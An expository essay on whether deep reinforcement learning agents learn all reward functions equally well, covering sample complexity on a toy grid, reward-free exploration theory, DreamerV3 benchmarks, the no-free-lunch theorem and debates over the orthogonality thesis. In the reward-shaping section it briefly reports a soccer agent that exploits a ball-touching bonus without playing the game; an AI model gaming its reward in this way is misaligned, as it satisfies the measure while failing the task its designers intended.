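# Are all reward functions equally learnable? Evidence from deep reinforcement learning on whether competence depends on the goal

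## What it means for a reward function to be learnable

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment (a video game, a simulated robot, a maze) and receives a number after each one. The reward function is the rule that sets these numbers, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects the highest total. The programmer chooses what to reward, and can reward the same agent for winning a game, losing it or standing still, often by editing a single line of code.

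It does not follow from this that the same training would make the agent equally good at whatever the line specifies. Testing whether it would requires a measure of how hard a reward function is to learn, which we can build using a toy example.

### A grid of 25 cells

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid and can move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. After eight moves the episode ends and the agent goes back to the start. The top-right corner is exactly eight moves from the start, and for now the reward function gives a reward of 1 for entering that corner and 0 for everything else.

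The agent's state is the cell it occupies (strictly, the cell plus the number of moves left). Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Most training starts at or near the random policy, which picks every action with equal probability. The return is the total reward from one episode, here either 0 or 1. In longer tasks researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field (Murphy, 2025), gives an example in which a factor of 0.99 makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Without a discount, an agent with unlimited time has no reason to prefer the short route to the long one.

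A value function gives the expected return from a state under some policy. The Q-function does the same for a state and a first action. On the grid, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, and 70 of them (four ups and four rights, in any order) end in the far corner. The starting cell therefore has a value of 70/65,536, or about 0.001, under the random policy, compared with 1 under an optimal policy. The random policy's Q-function favors good first moves only slightly, with a value of about 0.002 for up or right and exactly 0 for down or left.

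An agent on this grid can keep its Q-function in a table, with one entry per state and action. A table is impractical for an agent that plays from screen images, because it will rarely see the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network of many layers, which takes in a state and computes the values or the action. As Murphy notes, a table does not generalise, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. A network computes all its outputs from the same weights, so correcting its estimate for one state shifts its estimates for others. This helps a lot when similar states should have similar values, but when they shouldn't, each correction can undo an earlier one.

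### Counting the steps

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use a definition of cost that suits the question well. The sample complexity of an algorithm on a task is the smallest number of steps in the environment after which the algorithm has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy:

N = min { n : P( J(πₙ) = J\* ) ≥ 1/2 }

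Here πₙ is the policy that the algorithm returns after n steps, J(πₙ) is that policy's expected return, and J\* is the highest expected return any policy can achieve. To estimate N, one runs the algorithm several times and takes the median number of steps needed to find an optimal policy. A smaller N means the reward function is more learnable. Exact optimality is a strict standard for large tasks, so experimenters often accept a near-optimal policy, one whose return is above some threshold. The choice of threshold can change which of two reward functions looks harder to learn.

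One of the crudest possible algorithms for the grid plays random sequences of moves and keeps the first one that earns a reward. Each episode succeeds with probability 70/65,536. The chance of at least one success passes one half after 649 episodes, so N is about 5,200 steps.

The R-MAX algorithm, which seeks out states and actions it has not yet tried, does much better. Laidlaw and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of steps it needs in deterministic environments (those where an action always has the same result). The bound is the number of states times the number of actions times the length of the episode, which for the grid is 25 × 4 × 8 = 800 steps. It does not depend on the reward function, so for an algorithm thorough enough to try everything, all reward functions are roughly equally learnable, at least in the sense that the same upper bound applies to each.

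The trouble is scale. Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic tasks from standard benchmarks, the largest with tens of millions of states. At ten million states, ten actions and episodes of 100 steps, the same bound comes to ten billion steps. The most common deep learning algorithms do not explore this way in any case. They explore largely at random, and then it matters a great deal where the reward lies and whether random play gives any clue to it. (That clue is the basis of the effective horizon, the paper's measure of how far ahead an algorithm must search before random play is enough to rank its actions.)

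A reward function's learnability is defined only for a particular environment, a particular algorithm and, in deep reinforcement learning, a particular network.

### Five rewards on the same grid

Now keep the grid, the moves and the eight-step episode, and change only the reward.

| Reward | Rule on the grid | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 for entering the far corner, 0 otherwise | 1 |
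| Dense | 1 for a step towards the far corner, −1 for a step away, 0 for bumping into the wall | 8 |
| Smooth random | Draw a number for each cell by chance, average it with its neighbours, then keep the map fixed | Depends on the draw |
| Structureless random | Draw a separate number for each cell by chance, then keep the map fixed | Depends on the draw |
| Inverted | Any of the above, multiplied by minus one | 0 for the inverted sparse reward |

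The sparse and dense rewards have the same 70 optimal routes. They differ only in what the agent finds out along the way. Under the dense reward it can try each of the four actions from its current position, one per episode, keep one that pays 1, and move on to the next position. Eight positions, four actions and eight steps per episode make 256 steps at most, against about 5,200 for random search under the sparse reward. (The same step-by-step trick is useless there, because every action before the last pays 0.)

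Engineers exploit this through reward shaping, which adds bonuses for apparent progress to a sparse reward. But in Murphy's example, a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the game. The standard remedy is to assign each state s a potential Φ(s) and add only the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. These terms cancel out over a round trip, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

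Inverting a reward can change how much training it requires even more drastically. On this grid, learning to reach the far corner takes thousands of steps, while learning to avoid it takes almost none. Under the inverted sparse reward, the agent loses 1 for entering that corner, so every sequence of moves except the 70 that reach it is optimal. The random policy avoids the corner 99.9% of the time before any training.

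Neither of the two random rewards is hard on 25 cells. An agent that knows how its moves work can visit every cell in at most 25 episodes, or 200 steps, record each cell's reward in a table, and compute the best route. A smooth map doesn't help this agent, because a table can't take advantage of smoothness.

But suppose the grid had ten million cells and the agent could visit only a small fraction of them. On a smooth map, a network fitted to the visited cells can make a decent guess about the cells in between. The network can only memorise a structureless map, because the reward in one cell carries no information about the reward in the next. Even then, the value function may keep some pattern, since two neighbouring cells can both lead to the same high-reward cell a few moves on, but how much pattern remains has to be found by experiment.

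### A random reward is not a noisy one

A random reward function is drawn once and then stays fixed. If a cell is assigned a reward of 0.7, it gives 0.7 on every visit throughout training, so some routes across the grid are consistently better than others.

When a reward signal is noisy, the environment samples a new reward at every visit. In Murphy's notation, the distribution it samples from depends on the state and action, and the reward function is the average of that distribution. Suppose every cell gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average is then 0.5 everywhere, so all policies have the same expected return. There is nothing to learn, because the random policy is already optimal.

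A reward function can combine a fixed map with noise. The noise slows learning because the agent has to average it away. To tell a cell that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 from one that does so with probability 0.5, the agent needs around 200 visits to each before the difference is two standard errors above zero. Without noise, one visit to each would be enough. An agent that fails on a structureless map has failed to find a right answer, which pure noise doesn't have.

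### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that an agent could learn any goal may mean that one algorithm can be applied to any reward, that it learns every reward with a similar amount of training, or that one trained agent can switch between rewards.

Applicability is the easiest to defend, because a learning algorithm takes in rewards as numbers and runs whatever the numbers stand for. Laidlaw and colleagues prove something stronger for deterministic tasks with A actions and episodes of T steps. They show that a single algorithm solves all of them with a sample complexity of at most T⌈Aᵀ/2⌉, essentially by trying every sequence of actions. For a task the size of the grid, that is 262,144 steps. Their theorem also shows that, for any algorithm, some task of the same size needs almost that many steps, because the reward may lie at the end of just one sequence. With four actions and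 fifty steps the figure is about 3 × 10³¹, so an algorithm that can learn any reward in principle may never learn some of them in practice.

Even an agent that could learn any reward function might not be able to learn every goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) identifies tasks that no reward function can express if it depends only on the agent's current state and action. One is to go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the agent was already going, which its position does not record. Adding the last move to the state fixes this example, and Murphy points out that expanding the state to include the past always works in principle, but the agent then has more states and so more to learn.

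An algorithm that can be applied to any reward function may still need more training for some than for others, as the grid showed. Full-sized tasks vary in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues ran two standard deep algorithms for five million steps on each of their 155 tasks: PPO, which adjusts a policy network directly, and DQN, which trains a network to estimate the Q-function. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. These tasks differ in their environments as well as their rewards, so the counts don't show how much of the variation is due to the reward. Isolating the reward's effect requires holding the environment fixed, and often also some hardness measure, a number computed to predict how difficult a task is to learn.

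Switching concerns whether a trained agent can pursue a new reward function. In the standard set-up, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, the agent learns each task from scratch, with no prior knowledge of the environment or the task. If an agent is trained to reach the far corner of the grid and the reward then changes to 1 for every step spent in the starting cell, the agent will keep going to the corner and collect 0 out of a possible 8, even though the same algorithm could easily have learned the new reward. One way to make switching possible is to give the policy the goal as an extra input and train it on many goals at once. Murphy calls the result a universal policy. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a stricter standard by requiring the agent to produce optimal policies for reward functions it did not know during training,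 without further training, explicit planning or substantial computation once the new reward is given.

The ban on planning excludes the most obvious design for an agent that can change goals. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), an essay on how AI systems represent their goals, describes this design. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function ranks them, and a planner picks the best action, so in theory one can swap the reward function and leave the rest alone. Even if an agent of either type could switch goals perfectly, that would not show that its goals take similar amounts of training, since it may have needed far more samples for some than for others.

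### Why philosophers' claims come into it

This bears on the orthogonality thesis, an idea from the philosophy of AI that Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so an agent with almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. His thesis is about which agents are possible, and he adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. A learning curve therefore cannot refute the thesis. Even if PPO never finds the far corner, an agent that goes there is still possible, because someone could easily write one by hand.

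Other versions of the orthogonality thesis make stronger claims. *General purpose intelligence*, which defends a slightly narrower thesis, argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal, which is a claim about construction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises readers' slide from "few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible" to "all pairings are about equally likely". Taylor finds the ambiguity in Bostrom's phrase "in principle", because an agent might exist, in the mathematical sense, for every pairing while some pairings are much more natural and likely than others. *Orthogonality is expensive*, in a later wording, separates orthogonality in design (one can construct an agent for any goal) from orthogonality at runtime (one agent can change goals while operating). This distinction is close to the one between applicability and switching.

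Training experiments can provide evidence about how likely agents are to become competent at different goals. Deep reinforcement learning can produce competent agents, but its budget is always finite. If some rewards take a thousand times more samples to learn than others, a developer with a fixed budget will end up with competent agents for the rewards that need few samples and incompetent ones for the rest. This result is about behaviour and doesn't show whether a trained agent wants what it was rewarded for.

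Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a strong form of the thesis, in which creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it. This makes it harder to decide which results should count as evidence. He intends the claim to be true in practice and not merely by definition, but he also says that it need not hold for every architecture or every way of constructing agents. A sparse reward that PPO fails to learn is a weak objection, because a rare reward is hard for any agent to find. A structureless map is a more interesting case, because a planner given the whole map can compute the best route by the same routine arithmetic it would use for a smooth one, as long as it can work through all the states. If a network trained on samples does far worse on the structureless map, the extra difficulty comes from the way the network learns. That result would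 be consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, which allows exceptions for particular ways of building agents, but it would be strong evidence against the view that deep reinforcement learning produces equal competence at any goal.

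## The case that competence does not depend on the goal

Goal-agnostic competence is the claim that the competence training produces does not depend on which goal is rewarded. The core argument is that an agent predicts and plans by answering questions of fact, such as what will happen if it takes an action, or which of its options leads to the most of some outcome. The answers do not depend on whether the outcome is sensible or bizarre. Bostrom writes that intelligent search for plans "can be performed in the service of any goal".

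Yudkowsky illustrates this with an agent that wants only to make paperclips. If knowing some electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, the agent has as good a reason to learn it as a physicist does, even though it has no curiosity about physics. Bostrom generalises the point in a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. If that is right, much of what an agent learns for one goal would also be useful for another.

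Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, argues for the thesis by describing how one could build such agents. He considers it trivially true for designs like the planner described earlier, where designers can swap a separate utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). He also discusses AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, which maximises whatever reward signal it receives and does about as well as any agent could. Armstrong concedes that neural networks are a harder case because they have no separate utility function to swap.

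Another of his arguments does not assume a swappable utility function. Suppose someone builds an Oracle, an AI that accurately predicts the consequences of actions. A weaker agent with goal G could ask it about each available action and choose the one that best serves G. The combined system would be highly competent at achieving G, whatever G is.

Armstrong then lists what people who reject the thesis would have to believe. One item is that, for some goal G, no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever train a highly capable agent to pursue G. That would be an extraordinary claim, but the list is an argument only against people who think some goals are impossible to train into a capable agent. Someone who thinks that G can be learned, but takes a thousand times as much training as other goals, can agree with Armstrong on every point.

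### The exception for intractable goals

None of these writers claims that all goals are equally easy. Armstrong says that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as being less efficient, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motivations.

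Yudkowsky's strong form makes an exception for intractable goals, and this exception matters most for learnability. It says that a goal adds no difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal", so an intractable goal can still be harder to pursue. One such goal is to make the SHA512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. SHA512 scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to steer the output towards a chosen value. We would not know how to do this even if aliens offered us a fortune for every success, though we could make paperclips for the same reward. Yudkowsky argues more generally that if we could work out how to achieve an outcome for pay, then an agent that wants the outcome for its own sake can be at least as good at achieving it.

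The clause therefore allows for large differences in difficulty between goals. On the five-by-five grid, reaching the far corner takes more learning than avoiding it, and under the strong thesis this difference comes from the goals themselves. The thesis rules out a further penalty, where an agent pursuing G does worse than an equally capable agent that someone pays to pursue G.

In the comments on his page, Yudkowsky suggests that the thesis is true if the penalty is small enough for a paperclip maximiser to be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that he had assumed a stricter standard, with efficiency approaching 100% as systems become more sophisticated. He thinks 99% confidence in the thesis is much too high even if it requires only 50% efficiency, though he would still call that version "very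 likely".

Measuring a training algorithm's penalty on a reward requires comparing the resources it uses to learn that reward with those the best available method uses.

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, complains that people can read the thesis as "true-but-useless" when they defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they rely on it. The tractability clause is open to this complaint, because if every failure to learn a reward shows only that the goal was intractable, the thesis makes no prediction about which goals training will reach. Yudkowsky guards against part of this by counting only the search for actions as the goal's own difficulty, so trouble keeping the goal stable would count against him. Predicting training results from the thesis still requires an independent measure of a goal's difficulty.

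### A planner takes the reward as an input

In a small environment we can measure this difficulty exactly. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts at the last step of an episode and works backwards using two equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward function, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the best return still available from s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. On the grid, each move has only one possible result, so the planner does one addition for each combination of cell, action and step. With 25 cells, four actions and eight steps, that makes 800 additions. The planner uses the reward only as a number to add, so the total is the same whether the reward map is smooth, structureless or the inverse of either.

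This is the clearest case of goal-agnostic competence, but it requires a list of all the states and an accurate P. It also requires new computation for each new reward, which, as *Orthogonality is expensive* points out, an amortised policy avoids by storing the answers for one goal. An agent that starts without knowing P has to learn it from experience, and it is not obvious that it can do so without knowing what it will later use P for.

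### One dataset for every reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved that an agent can collect the data it needs before it knows the reward function. Their agent first explores for K episodes without receiving any rewards. It is then given a reward function and has to compute a near-optimal policy from that data, without interacting with the environment again.

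The agent explores by setting its own rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, it gives a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then runs an existing learning algorithm to find policies that reach that state at that step. It pools these policies, draws from them at random to collect its main dataset, and estimates P by counting how often each action led to each next state. States that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability don't matter much, because they can't add much to the return under any reward function.

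The same data work for every reward function because a policy's expected return is the sum, over states and steps, of the probability of being in that state at that step times the reward for what the policy does there. The agent only has to learn the probabilities. With enough data, the model's estimate of the return is within ε of the truth for every policy and reward function simultaneously. Suppose the planner then finds a policy within ε of the best one in the model. The model may underestimate the optimal policy's return by ε, the planner's policy may fall short of the model's best by ε, and the model may overestimate that policy's return by ε. The policy's true return is therefore at most 3ε below the optimum, and more data can make this gap as small as desired.

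The number of exploration episodes satisfies

K ≤ c · [ H⁵S²Aι / ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³ / ε ], with ι = log(SAH / pε)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, ε the permitted shortfall from the optimal return, p the permitted probability of failure and c a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Nothing in the bound depends on the reward function, which, as Jin and colleagues emphasise, an adversary may design.

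On the grid, S = 25, A = 4 and H = 8. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring c and the logarithms, the first term is about 8 billion episodes and the second is about 33 trillion. Both are far more than this grid needs, since an agent can cover it in 25 episodes. The numbers are so large because the guarantee has to hold for every environment of that size, including ones where moves have random results, and because the second term becomes negligible only when ε is extremely small.

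The more informative calculation is how many more episodes an agent needs when it does not know its reward in advance. Jin and colleagues show that any reward-free method with this guarantee needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, whereas an agent that knows its reward needs on the order of SAH²/ε². With the grid's numbers, these are 16 million and 640,000. The ratio equals the number of states, so it is 25 for the grid and would be ten million for an environment with ten million states. The gap arises because an agent with one known reward only has to find out which actions are better for that reward, while an agent that must be ready for any reward has to learn the whole distribution of next states.

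Later work reduced the number of episodes needed. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives a simpler algorithm with a better bound. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant in which the agent prepares for N reward functions instead of all possible ones. The number of episodes then grows with the number of states, S, instead of S², and only with the logarithm of N, so preparing for a thousand goals takes three times as many episodes as preparing for ten.

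*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two-phase scheme beyond tables to environments described by d numerical features. The bound then depends on d rather than the number of states, so an environment with ten million states is manageable if 50 features capture it. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that, in this setting, not knowing the reward adds essentially nothing to the amount of experience needed. However, these linear models assume that the reward is also a weighted sum of the features. A reward that assigned unrelated values to ten million cells would need about ten million features, so the small bound does not cover the rewards whose learnability is most in doubt.

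The theory strongly supports goal-agnostic competence when an agent can explore systematically and list every state. Most deep learning agents do neither, so whether their competence is also independent of the goal is an empirical question.

### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

For years, moving a deep learning algorithm from video games to robots meant retuning its settings. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this need with DreamerV3, an algorithm they ran on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. DreamerV3 has three neural networks. A world model compresses what the agent observes and predicts the results of its actions, including the reward. An actor practises on 16-step sequences that the world model generates, and a critic estimates the return after those steps.

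| Domain | Tasks | Training budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 57 | 200 million frames | Beats MuZero, a strong planning algorithm |
| ProcGen (games with randomised levels) | 16 | 50 million frames | Matches the best tuned specialist |
| DMLab (3D mazes and similar) | 30 | 100 million frames | Beats agents trained for 1 billion steps |
| Atari, small budget | 26 | 400,000 frames | Beats all but one method, which is hard to compare |
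| Control from body-sensor readings | 18 | 500,000 steps | New best |
| Control from images | 20 | 1 million steps | New best |
| BSuite (diagnostic tests) | 23, in 468 versions | Varies | New best |
| Minecraft diamond | 1 | 100 million steps | Every agent finds a diamond |

Dreamer also beat PPO, which used fixed settings too, in every domain. The result that drew the most attention was in Minecraft, where the agent has to obtain 12 items in sequence, from raw materials to a diamond. Dreamer was the first algorithm to do this without human demonstrations or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. Hafner and colleagues used the default settings because tuning on such a slow task was impractical.

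Much of the engineering deals with the size and frequency of rewards. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 leaves its optimal policies unchanged but can make an algorithm fail if its settings suit small numbers. Dreamer's networks therefore predict a compressed version of each reward, sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9. Dreamer also scales large returns down to a standard range but leaves small ones alone, to avoid amplifying noise when rewards are sparse. In BSuite, Dreamer's gains over earlier algorithms were especially large on the tests of reward scale. Some of the apparent difference in difficulty between reward functions therefore came from the algorithms, and better engineering removed it.

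An experiment on 14 of the tasks more directly supports the view that competence does not depend on the goal. The world model normally learns its internal representation both by reconstructing the agent's observations and by predicting rewards and returns. Only the second signal depends on the goal. Hafner and colleagues switched off each signal in turn and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. Given the same observations, most of what shapes Dreamer's representation would therefore be the same for another goal. But the observations do depend on the goal, because an actor trained on the reward chooses the actions that produce them. The actor and critic also need the reward to learn.

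Using the same settings for every task also doesn't mean that every task takes the same amount of training. Minecraft had 200 times the step budget of the sensor-based control tasks, and researchers chose these budgets in advance instead of measuring how many steps each task needed. In Scientific American (2025), Hafner puts the time to a first diamond at around nine days of continuous play, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human. Dreamer beat rival algorithms on average, but this doesn't show that it reached a near-optimal policy on every task. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which adds a different kind of memory to the design, describes its performance as uneven and its success at the diamond task as occasional. That report and Hafner's may both be right, since an agent can find a diamond at some point in training and still fail in most episodes.

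The claim that Dreamer can learn many tasks with fixed settings has held up reasonably well. A version of the work published in *Nature* as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) again used one configuration for over 150 tasks. But researchers who apply Dreamer elsewhere don't always keep its defaults. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) builds on the official code and takes its settings for Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks, from another paper. The defaults might have worked there too, but in this example "fixed settings" describes the original experiments better than it describes later practice.

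Newer systems separate competence from the goal further. Dreamer trains a new agent for each task, but *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* introduces Newt, a single world model that receives its task as a language instruction. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 200 tasks with demonstrations, which can spare an agent much of the search for reward. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* presents Dreamer 4, which practises Minecraft tasks entirely inside a learned world model while a learned reward model detects success. This is close to the arrangement Armstrong had in mind, in which one part of the system makes predictions and another contains the goal.

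### Benchmark rewards as a selected sample

The obvious objection to this evidence is that people picked the rewards. Jin and colleagues note that practitioners often engineer reward functions by trial and error until they get the behaviour they want, so the ones they keep are ones some algorithm could learn. Benchmarks probably go through a similar filter, since a task on which every algorithm scores zero is no use for comparing them. Game designers write scoring rules that human players can follow. Even the Minecraft task rewards the agent for items on the way to the diamond.

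The sample is also tiny. If each cell of the five-by-five grid gives a reward of either 0 or 1, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible reward maps, and people would think to write down only a handful of them. Success on 150 chosen tasks is very weak evidence that an agent could learn a typical member of such a set.

Defenders of goal-agnostic competence can fairly reply that researchers chose some of these tasks because algorithms kept failing at them. The diamond task was the subject of international competitions in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and BSuite was built to expose particular weaknesses in algorithms. Nobody adjusted those rewards to suit Dreamer, but they may still all suit learners of some kind. An experienced human can find a diamond in about 20 minutes, which already makes it an unusual goal among all the goals one could define in Minecraft.

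A second reply is that strange goals can still have structure. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips. Nobody would choose these as benchmarks, but they are quite orderly as reward functions. For example, one more paperclip is always slightly better, and similar situations contain similar numbers of paperclips. If Dreamer's success depends on that kind of order, Dreamer could also succeed at most of the goals that philosophers worry about, even if it fails on a random map.

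The third reply is that the reward-free theorem covers every reward function, including those an adversary picks to cause trouble, so selection can't explain the result. But the theorem relies on systematic exploration, and the amount required grows with the square of the number of states. Dreamer's environments have far too many states for that. For an arbitrary reward in a large environment, neither the theorem nor the benchmarks provide much evidence. The evidence has to come instead from cases where nobody chose the reward, such as agents trained on many random reward functions.

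## The case that competence is tied to the goal

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge accepts that a planner with a separate world model and reward function can switch to any goal. But he argues that many trained agents don't work this way, because planning afresh before every action takes too much computation.

In the five-by-five grid, a planner that recalculates everything before each move does 800 additions for the first move, 700 for the second and so on down to 100, or 3,600 for the episode. An agent that has stored the best move for each cell and step only looks up eight entries. It does the computation once, during training, and then reuses the results, which researchers call amortisation. Amos (2022), in a tutorial on the technique, writes that it can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch, because it exploits the structure that similar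 problems share.

The agent loses flexibility. Its table has at most 200 entries (25 cells times eight steps), and each is the best move for one particular reward. Storing the answers for every reward map of zeros and ones would take about 6.7 billion entries. The planner needs only the results of 100 moves and its current reward.

Millidge adds that specialisation can extend to the world model. An agent trained only on reward, as in the original deep Q-learning work, learns what is relevant to that reward and discards the rest. If the cells of the grid had colours that did not affect the reward, training would not lead the network to record them. The network would then have to learn the colours from the beginning if a later reward were given for standing on red cells.

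This weakens the argument that agents with different goals would learn much the same things. A paperclip maximiser has reason to study electromagnetism, but on a fixed budget it would presumably learn more metallurgy and less number theory than an agent trained to prove theorems about primes. Each might be excellent at its own job and poor at the other's.

So far the argument is only about switching rewards. A policy trained on reward A could do badly on reward B even if B would have been no harder to learn from the start. To conclude that B is harder to learn, we must also assume that efficient training relies on structure that some rewards have and others lack. Millidge does say that efficient agents exploit structure, and he presents the high inefficiency of full generality as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem.

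### Replies to the essay

Much of the discussion under *Orthogonality is expensive* was about the name. Millidge had originally put the distinction between orthogonality in design and orthogonality at runtime in a footnote. One reader, who had always taken the design version to be the core of the thesis, was very confused until they reached it. Millidge agreed to move it into the main text and suggested "well factoredness" as a possible name for what he had in mind. Another reader objected that the thesis only says that intelligence and goals need not be tied together, which leaves open whether they are tied together in current systems. That seems right, and it means that Millidge's argument leaves Bostrom's thesis standing. (*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also considers "orthogonality" a poor name for a claim about mere possibility.)

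On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of a summary of *Orthogonality is expensive* made the same objection in terms of logic. The thesis they knew was that for any goal, there is some possible agent that pursues it, whereas Millidge argues against the claim that a single agent could take on any goal. A second reader replied that the first version is trivially true, and that people usually rely on something stronger when they argue about AI risk. This reader thought the stronger argument may fail if goals and ability are highly correlated, "as they are currently for deep learning systems". The reader gave no measurements to support this correlation, which is the claim at issue here.

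Two of the replies on LessWrong make rough predictions. One is that a game-playing agent would be easy to align with power-seeking and hard to align with banter, and that the reverse would be true of a chat agent. The other is that foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) have "a more limited type of orthogonality", meaning they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, including most goals a human might have. Both predictions concern how far a new goal is from what an agent has already learned. Some rewards could still be harder than others for an untrained network to learn, but for different reasons.

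### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, study a search through a finite set of candidates. An objective f gives each candidate a score. The search algorithm evaluates one candidate at a time, never the same one twice, and can use all the scores it has seen to choose the next. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any number of evaluations m, the theorem states that

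Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a₂)

where y₁, …, yₘ are the scores in the order the algorithm sees them, and both sums run over every possible objective f. If all objectives are equally likely, every algorithm therefore has the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. It follows that any measure of success that depends only on the scores has the same average for every algorithm, including random search.

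An example with three candidates, A, B and C, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why. There are 2³ = 8 possible objectives. A fixed search tries A, then B, then C. An adaptive search starts with C, then tries A if C scored 0 or B if C scored 1, and finishes with the remaining candidate.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed search sees | Tries to first 1 | Adaptive search sees | Tries to first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
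| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Each search produces each of the eight possible score sequences exactly once, and each needs 11 tries in total to find a 1 in the seven objectives that contain one. The adaptive search saves a total of three tries across two objectives and loses a total of three across three others. Its rule for using C's score can't help, because that score carries no information about the other candidates. If C scores 0, four objectives remain possible, and A scores 1 in two of them.

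An algorithm that beats random search on some objectives must therefore do worse than random search on the rest. Wolpert and Macready conclude that one should be very wary of generalising from an algorithm's results on a few sample problems. Their warning also applies to the benchmark evidence for competence that does not depend on the goal.

The theorem does not identify any objective as a hard one, however. The fixed search is slowest when only C scores 1, and the adaptive search solves that objective on its first try. What does make objectives easier for every algorithm, on average, is having more winning candidates. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of evaluations needed to find one of n winners among |X| candidates:

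E = (|X| + 1) / (n + 1)

We can apply this to the grid by treating each of the 65,536 sequences of eight moves as a candidate. On average over every way of placing the winners, a search takes about 32,769 episodes with one winning sequence and about 923 with 70, whatever the algorithm. An algorithm suited to one particular placement can do far better.

### What the uniform average covers

Nobody draws training goals uniformly from all possible objectives. Wolpert and Macready write that a practitioner's problems certainly won't follow a uniform distribution, and that they chose it mainly for theoretical reasons. They also show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems, so it does well if the objectives it solves quickly are also the likely ones. But they add that an algorithm benefits from structure in the problems only if its design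 reflects that structure.

The uniform average consists almost entirely of objectives with no pattern. A standard measure of pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of the bit strings of a given length can be compressed by k bits or more. For 20 bits, that is about one string in 524,000. Nearly all the goals that people train agents for, and the strange ones that philosophers imagine, have short descriptions, such as "Maximise the number of paperclips".

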